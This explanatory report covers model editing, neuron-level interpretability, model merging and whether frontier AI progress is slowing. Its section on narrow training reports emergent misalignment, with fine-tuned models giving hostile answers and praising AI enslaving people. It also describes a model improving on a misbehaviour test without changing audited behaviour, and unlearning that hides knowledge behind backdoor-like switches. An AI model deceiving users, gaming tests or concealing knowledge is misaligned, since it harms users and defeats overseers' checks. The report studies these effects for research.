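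Most editing scores also don't measure whether a changed fact alters the answers that depend on it. If a model learns that a country has a new president, its answer about the president's spouse should change too. WikiBigEdit tests this with questions that combine two facts without naming the person or thing that connects them. After about 17,000 edits with StableEdit, Mistral-7B recalled 79% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 37% of the combined questions, up from 30% before editing. If it recalled each fact independently 79% of the time and could always combine them, it would answer about 62% correctly. With AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3 recalled 63% of the edited facts but answered almost none of the combined questions correctly.

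## Can a large network be changed one part at a time?

Developers can change some parts of a large network separately, but they can't reliably predict how far a change will spread. Recent studies suggest that most neurons in language models have one recognisable function, which would make these networks more orderly than researchers used to think. But several abilities can still share a part that has a clear function, and a single ability can depend on many parts. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples sometimes alters a model's whole character and sometimes has little effect outside situations similar to those examples.

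### Superposition

A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer. Its inputs determine its activation, a single number. The neuron multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, by this activation and adds the result to the model's internal activity. If each neuron represented one concept, a developer might be able to change a concept by changing its neuron.

Early studies made changing a large network one part at a time seem impractical. In one image model, for example, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a combination of neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

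Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, A, B and C. The network could give A the activations (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87) and C (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction, adds up the results and ignores a negative total. When only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network reads A correctly. When A and B are both present, their totals fall to 0.5 each. Sharing neurons therefore works well if the concepts seldom occur together.

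This arrangement makes it hard for a developer to change one concept alone. Switching off the first neuron removes A completely but also weakens B and C by a quarter, so the neuron is pleiotropic. Researchers responded by training a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. They then studied those features instead of the neurons.

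### Neurons with one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. In a 2019 example, an image model seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

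A better test of superposition is to vary the number of neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and 99–100% of those neurons became interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, these versions should have mixed them most, but they did not.

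Cammarata made a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many jobs that seemed unrelated had grown out of the original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence.

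Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Counting poles separately also obscures the fact that both poles of a neuron use the same output vector, with opposite signs, so changing that vector affects both jobs.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's activity. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

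Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata found that such features were mostly copies of existing neurons.

This is strong evidence against the view that networks mix concepts arbitrarily throughout, but it doesn't rule out some mixing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes most neurons as having a single dominant role, but some as having several unrelated ones.

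### How many neurons a prediction needs

A change to one neuron should have fewer side effects if most predictions don't depend on that neuron. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

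The pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, point out that this test left one group untouched, the one that processes every token. Including it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. They then tested 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are the results for models without a router:

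| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. If two unrelated tokens used random sets of neurons, the second would need about 38% of the first one's neurons in the smallest model and 22% in the largest. Larger models may therefore have more room to keep computations separate, although real sets aren't random and a complicated ability involves many tokens.

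### Readable parts that don't change separately

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John". It contributes both when the model names the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is easy to understand because it adds the same name each time, but a developer who altered it to correct one of these facts could damage the other.

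Changing a single neuron may also have no effect. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. A model can reach the same answer by several routes, much as cells have two partly overlapping pathways for breaking down glucose. This makes the answer robust, but a developer who wants to remove the fact has to find every route.

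A part can also look relevant without influencing the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to represent green and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature affected the colour codes that web designers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

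To test how well descriptions of features predict their effects, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer. They asked a language model, Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only examples of the text that activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, little better than chance. Adding the words each feature promoted and the later features it connected to improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that a part with a clear label may not control the behaviour the label describes.

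### Two networks that draw the same skull

Individual neurons can have clear jobs even if the network as a whole has a poor design. Suppose one neuron handles addition in physics problems and another handles addition in accounting. The network would have to learn a better method of addition twice. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call such duplication "fracture". They use "entanglement" for the opposite fault, where abilities that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both, even when the network's outputs are perfect.

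Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. A network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. On the website Picbreeder, visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose which networks would become parents of the next generation. Mutation changed the networks' weights and added neurons and connections. Nobody set an overall goal, and visitors often changed direction when something interesting appeared. One line of networks eventually produced a picture of a skull.

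Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to draw the same picture. The two skulls looked identical, but the activity inside the networks differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides became symmetric only at the output.

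The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some single weights changed the height of the mouth or made an eye wink while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortions. To check that the difference didn't depend on varying single weights, they also moved the networks in random directions through weight space, and the difference remained.

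Whether parts of a network share a weight or have separate ones affects which improvements are within reach. Suppose a picture scores well only if its two sides match, and wider eyes would improve it. If one weight controls both eyes, a single change is enough. If each eye has its own weight, widening either one alone makes the picture worse while widening both improves it, a pattern called reciprocal sign epistasis. A gradient calculated from the whole picture could still change both weights together, but one calculated only from examples of the left eye would leave the right eye's weight unchanged.

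Reuse also causes pleiotropy, because a weight that controls both eyes affects two parts of the picture. This is useful when the parts should change together but harmful when they should change separately. A good design therefore needs shared parts for the regularities that later tasks will preserve, but nobody can identify those regularities from present performance alone.

### How little of this researchers have tested on large models

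The skull comparison involves very few networks, and they differ in more than whether they were trained with a gradient. The evolved network grew from a simpler one, and its goals changed along the way. Visitors also tended to keep breeding from pictures whose offspring interested them, which may have selected for evolvability directly. The trained network had only one picture to learn, whereas a language model learns from a vast variety of text and so has many more chances to reuse the same computation.

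A follow-up from November 2026, *Are UFOs Real?*, suggests that Picbreeder's unusual history isn't essential. It reports that training networks on the task while also pushing them toward regular internal patterns made their activity more like that of the evolved networks. This agrees with the simulations in which penalizing connections produced modules under a fixed goal. Another follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), extends the comparison to forgetting, again using Picbreeder networks in some experiments.

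The evidence from language models is limited. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on the objects being counted, but this is only one pair of questions, and other differences in wording might explain the error.

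Newer models seldom make such mistakes. Kumar and colleagues reply that good answers don't prove the fracture has gone, since the trained network's skull was also perfect. *Are UFOs Real?* argues that a modern model could be broadly competent by combining many separate rules of thumb, and that fracture is most likely in subjects with little training data. Both arguments are reasonable, but they mean that only tests of a model's internal structure or its response to change can settle the question.

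In one such test, most of Gan and Isola's noisy copies of a 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat the original on primary-school maths. Changes to the trained skull network, by contrast, nearly always damaged the picture. The amounts of change aren't comparable, and a network can tolerate noise without being well organised. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that a large language model is as fragile as the skull network.

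### Adding separate fine-tunings together

Model merging tests more directly whether developers can improve abilities separately. If θ₀ stands for the weights of a pretrained model and θ_A for its weights after fine-tuning on task A, the difference is called a task vector:

$$\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$$

A developer can make task vectors for several tasks and add them all to the original model:

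$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\tau_A + \tau_B + \dots)$$

where λ is a scaling factor, usually below one. This needs no further training. If the improvements were independent, the merged model would do every task as well as the separate models.

The earlier example of two edited facts shows why changes that work separately may not work together. Editing fact A alone adds (3, 0) to the original weights, and editing fact B alone adds (0.6, 0.8). Adding both changes gives outputs of 5.6 and 4.8, when the targets are 5 and 3. Each change is correct for the original model but was calculated without the other. Scaling both changes by two thirds gives 4.4 and 3.9, which still misses both targets, but by less than one.

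Watts and colleagues' formula for forgetting gives a rough estimate of the interference in a large network. Once fine-tuning has brought the loss on task A to a minimum, adding another task's vector raises that loss in proportion to the curvature and to d², the square of the distance the weights move. When a developer merges eight models at full strength, seven other vectors move the weights away from each task's minimum. If those vectors have equal lengths, d² is seven times as large as for one vector when they are at right angles to one another, and 49 times as large when they all point the same way.

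Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and found that vectors for different tasks were usually nearly perpendicular. Across eight image-classification tasks, merging two models kept about 99% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept about 91%. So the effects came close to adding, but more accuracy was lost as more tasks were merged.

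Larger models appear to merge better. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, merged up to eight language models at a time, using models of 1 to 64 billion parameters. When the models were larger, the merged model kept more of their separate performance, and the choice of merging method mattered less. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that the lowest loss achievable by merging falls as models grow. Merging more fine-tuned models brings the loss closer to that limit, with diminishing returns.

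Part of this advantage may come from larger models' higher scores before fine-tuning. Suppose a model scores 80% before fine-tuning, 90% after fine-tuning and 86% after merging. The merged model has kept 96% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy but only 60% of its gain. A higher starting score raises the first percentage even if merging removes the same share of the gain. Comparing the share of the gain that survives, in models with similar starting scores, would be a fairer test of whether size makes improvements more independent.

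Merging also works less well when the fine-tuned models don't have clearly separate specialities. *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on four base models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each. Simply adding task vectors was the only method that reliably improved performance. More elaborate methods, including several designed to reduce interference, usually made the models worse. Those methods try to identify which weights matter for each task, so their failure suggests that researchers still can't locate the separate parts of an improvement well.

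### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that seems to have nothing to do with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that didn't involve code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers praised the idea of AI enslaving people.

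The broad change almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, as well as how to write the code.

This is pleiotropy, and its cause can be identified. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in fine-tuned models, including some with this kind of misalignment, with the same neurons in the original models. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining. If one of these functions influences many behaviours, strengthening it for one task will affect the others.

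Gradient descent may even be more likely to produce a broad change than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that training a model to give bad advice in only one subject required an added penalty to stop the behaviour from spreading. The broad solution reached a lower loss and was more robust to noise in the weights. Developers therefore can't assume that training on narrow examples will produce a narrow change.

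Broad connections can also make repairs easier. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. This suggests that the harmful training had mainly strengthened something many behaviours share, rather than damaging hundreds of them separately.

Such side effects are easy to miss in ordinary tests. Gröger and colleagues' shift adapters barely lowered accuracy on other tasks, but a model's attitude to users can change without affecting its accuracy at maths or translation, so accuracy tests wouldn't detect the change.

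### When training stays too narrow

Training can also change a model's behaviour too narrowly. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its Claude models had often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

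*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model faced fictional dilemmas and could choose to misbehave. Training the model on similar cases improved its scores on this test but not in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it instead to advise people about ethical dilemmas, a quite different situation, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The second kind of training presumably affected something the model uses in both situations, while the first could improve scores just by teaching it how to act in scenarios like the test.

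Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis would explain narrow effects by fracture, meaning that the model has separate mechanisms for good behaviour in different contexts. A simpler possibility is that training stops changing a model once it handles the examples well, and a rule that covers only those examples may be the easiest one to learn. Lindsey's observation fits both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would have to find out whether the model used different mechanisms in the two contexts before training.

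Attempts to remove knowledge have a similar weakness. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the information instead of removing it, in some cases through something like a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour under certain conditions. Adding a switch can be easier than removing knowledge that a model can reach by several routes, and it still lowers the test score. The model then has an extra part, and later fine-tuning can still expose the knowledge.

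### Building separate parts during training

Developers can create modules during pretraining instead of looking for them in a finished network. Anthropic researchers tried this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They reserved some of a model's parameters for a type of dangerous knowledge and blocked the gradient so that text labelled as dangerous changed only those parameters. After training, they could remove the knowledge by setting the reserved parameters to zero. Restoring it through fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as after a common unlearning method.

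*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes modules that developers can switch on or off to control what a model knows. These methods show that gradient descent can produce separable parts if the training procedure requires them. But developers have to choose the boundaries and label the relevant text before training starts, so the modules help only with changes they planned for.

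## Is progress at the frontier slowing as models grow more complex?

Progress at the frontier, meaning in the most capable models, isn't slowing, and by several measures it sped up in 2026. But the speed of progress is different from the ease of improvement, which is how much developers gain from each unit of effort. Progress can speed up while each gain takes more effort, if total effort grows quickly enough, and this is probably what has happened.

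Developers usually advance the frontier by training new models with better recipes instead of modifying one model indefinitely. The training recipe is the genotype, in biological terms. The frontier could therefore advance quickly even if every finished model were hard to change.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. For a fixed recipe, a simple version is

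$$L = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. If α is 0.05, lowering the loss by 10% takes 8.2 times as much computation:

| Loss | Total computation | Extra computation for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1 | |
| 2.70 | 8 | 7 |
| 2.43 | 68 | 60 |
| 2.19 | 557 | 489 |

Each step requires about eight times the resources of the one before. The fitness of Lenski's *E. coli* populations follows a similar curve, which keeps rising but more and more slowly.

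These diminishing returns needn't slow progress. A developer who multiplies computation by 8.2 every year lowers the loss by 10% every year. If the developer multiplies it by 68 in one year instead, the loss falls by 19% and progress seems to accelerate, although the scaling law hasn't changed.

Better training recipes can substitute for computation. A recipe that reaches the same loss with a sixth of the computation has the same effect as a sixfold increase in computing power. Researchers call such gains algorithmic progress.

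### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

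An exponential rise in time horizon can come from a steady percentage fall in errors. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. A horizon of one hour then means a 50% chance of failure per hour, and a horizon of 27 hours means 2.5%. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two lowers the hourly failure rate by 21 percentage points, while doubling it from 13.5 hours to 27 lowers it by 2.5 points. Progress can therefore look exponential when measured by time horizon but seem to slow when measured by hourly failure rate.

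The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

These tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

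### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI measured it on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

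In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

Part of the acceleration may be delayed progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, it makes sense to average over the whole period. From the start of 2024 to November 2026, the two fitted lines imply an average fall of about 0.06 a year, less than half the recent rate. That would still be faster than in 2022 and 2023, but the acceleration would be much smaller.

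The flat part of the curve could also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 1.0 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has a loss of 1.11 per token. A better model could therefore show no improvement in loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

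### Loss and ability can improve at different times

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a model can still improve a lot after its pretraining loss has stopped falling.

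Progress on broad measures of ability sped up well before progress on OpenAI's loss did. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and the highest score on that index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures. Those three mainly covered programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier.

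Progress at the frontier sped up in 2026, as measured by loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note on why the improvement in OpenAI's loss accelerated sevenfold while two capability indexes stayed on their earlier trends. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The acceleration in loss therefore doesn't mean that models' abilities are improving seven times as fast.

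### More effort or easier gains?

The speed of progress is the gain from each unit of effort multiplied by the effort per year. If a company triples its research effort, counting staff, AI assistance and computation for experiments, and its models then improve twice as fast, progress has accelerated, but each unit of effort yields a third less than before.

All three kinds of effort have grown. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the revenue of leading AI companies, which helps pay for staff and computing power, was growing faster. AI also does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help. If so,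 the acceleration is mainly evidence of more research effort and doesn't show that models have become easier to improve.

Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

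Another possible cause is a new training method. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same method later. If this explanation is right, the method made improvement easier, at least for a while, but the gain might shrink as developers use up what it can offer.

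Whether models are getting easier to improve also depends on whether effort is measured in training computation or in research, since gains per unit of one can rise while gains per unit of the other fall. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, so each training operation achieves much more than it used to. But finding better training methods takes researchers and many experimental runs, and Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

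### Returns to research effort

Economists study the second question by comparing the growth of a technology with the growth of the research behind it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define the returns to research, r, as the number of times AI software doubles in capacity for each doubling of cumulative research effort:

$$r = \frac{\log_2(\text{growth in software capacity})}{\log_2(\text{growth in cumulative effort})}$$

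One measure of software capacity is efficiency, or how much a model can do with a given amount of computation. If efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort quadruples, r is 0.5. After 1,000 researcher-years of work, a field would then need 3,000 more to double efficiency, 12,000 for the next doubling and 48,000 for the one after that.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. This number is greater than one for any positive r, so doublings always get harder in this model. The value r = 1 matters for a different reason. Suppose AI did all the research, on a fixed amount of hardware, and every doubling of efficiency let twice as many AI researchers run at once. The time needed for each doubling would then change by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2:

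| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling if AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.4 | 1.64 times | 0.82 times |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times |

If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until it approaches some limit. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Improvement gets harder even when r is above 1, but the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for it.

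### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields:

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They raised their estimate for AI software to account for improvements made after pretraining and for entirely new abilities. Their best guess was 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. Even at 4, each doubling would take 19% more effort than the last.

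The measures of effort are crude. The image-recognition estimate counts the people who published papers in the field, regardless of their skill or how much computation they used. If computation for experiments grew faster than the number of authors, the true r is lower. The figure for algorithms in general is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Counting people will become even less informative as AI does more of the work.

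The same rate of progress can imply either an intelligence explosion or a gradual slowdown, depending on how fast research effort is growing, which is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. If cumulative research effort doubles each year, r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort, is 2.6, which is consistent with an explosion. If effort grows eightfold each year, r is 0.86, which is consistent with a slowdown.

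### Gains that depend on scale

Estimates of efficiency may also be too high because some improvements work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old recipe would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new recipe seems 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company tries the new recipe with only 10^25 operations, the old one needs 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so the gain at that fixed amount of computation is 2.5 times.

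Using the smaller gain would lower r by about a quarter, for example from 1.4 to 1.07. Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, because companies probably compare recipes every few months, before computation has grown much. The correction matters most when r is already close to 1.

Historical evidence suggests that the gains from some algorithmic improvements depend heavily on scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes tests on a model with 165 million parameters, where three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.5. Published estimates of the savings from the transformer, the design behind modern language models, range from a factor of 10 to 50 in large models. However, Josephson's team tested only one small model and measured only pretraining loss, so their classification of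 improvements relies partly on earlier studies.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested whether improvements interfere with one another by training small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Adding the separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two interacted little. A developer could generally adopt a better dataset without losing the benefit of a better recipe.

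Multiplying the two factors gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far below Ho and colleagues' estimate. Patel and Han's models used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and their experiment left out unpublished methods and training after pretraining. They suggest that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure. Better data may also matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.
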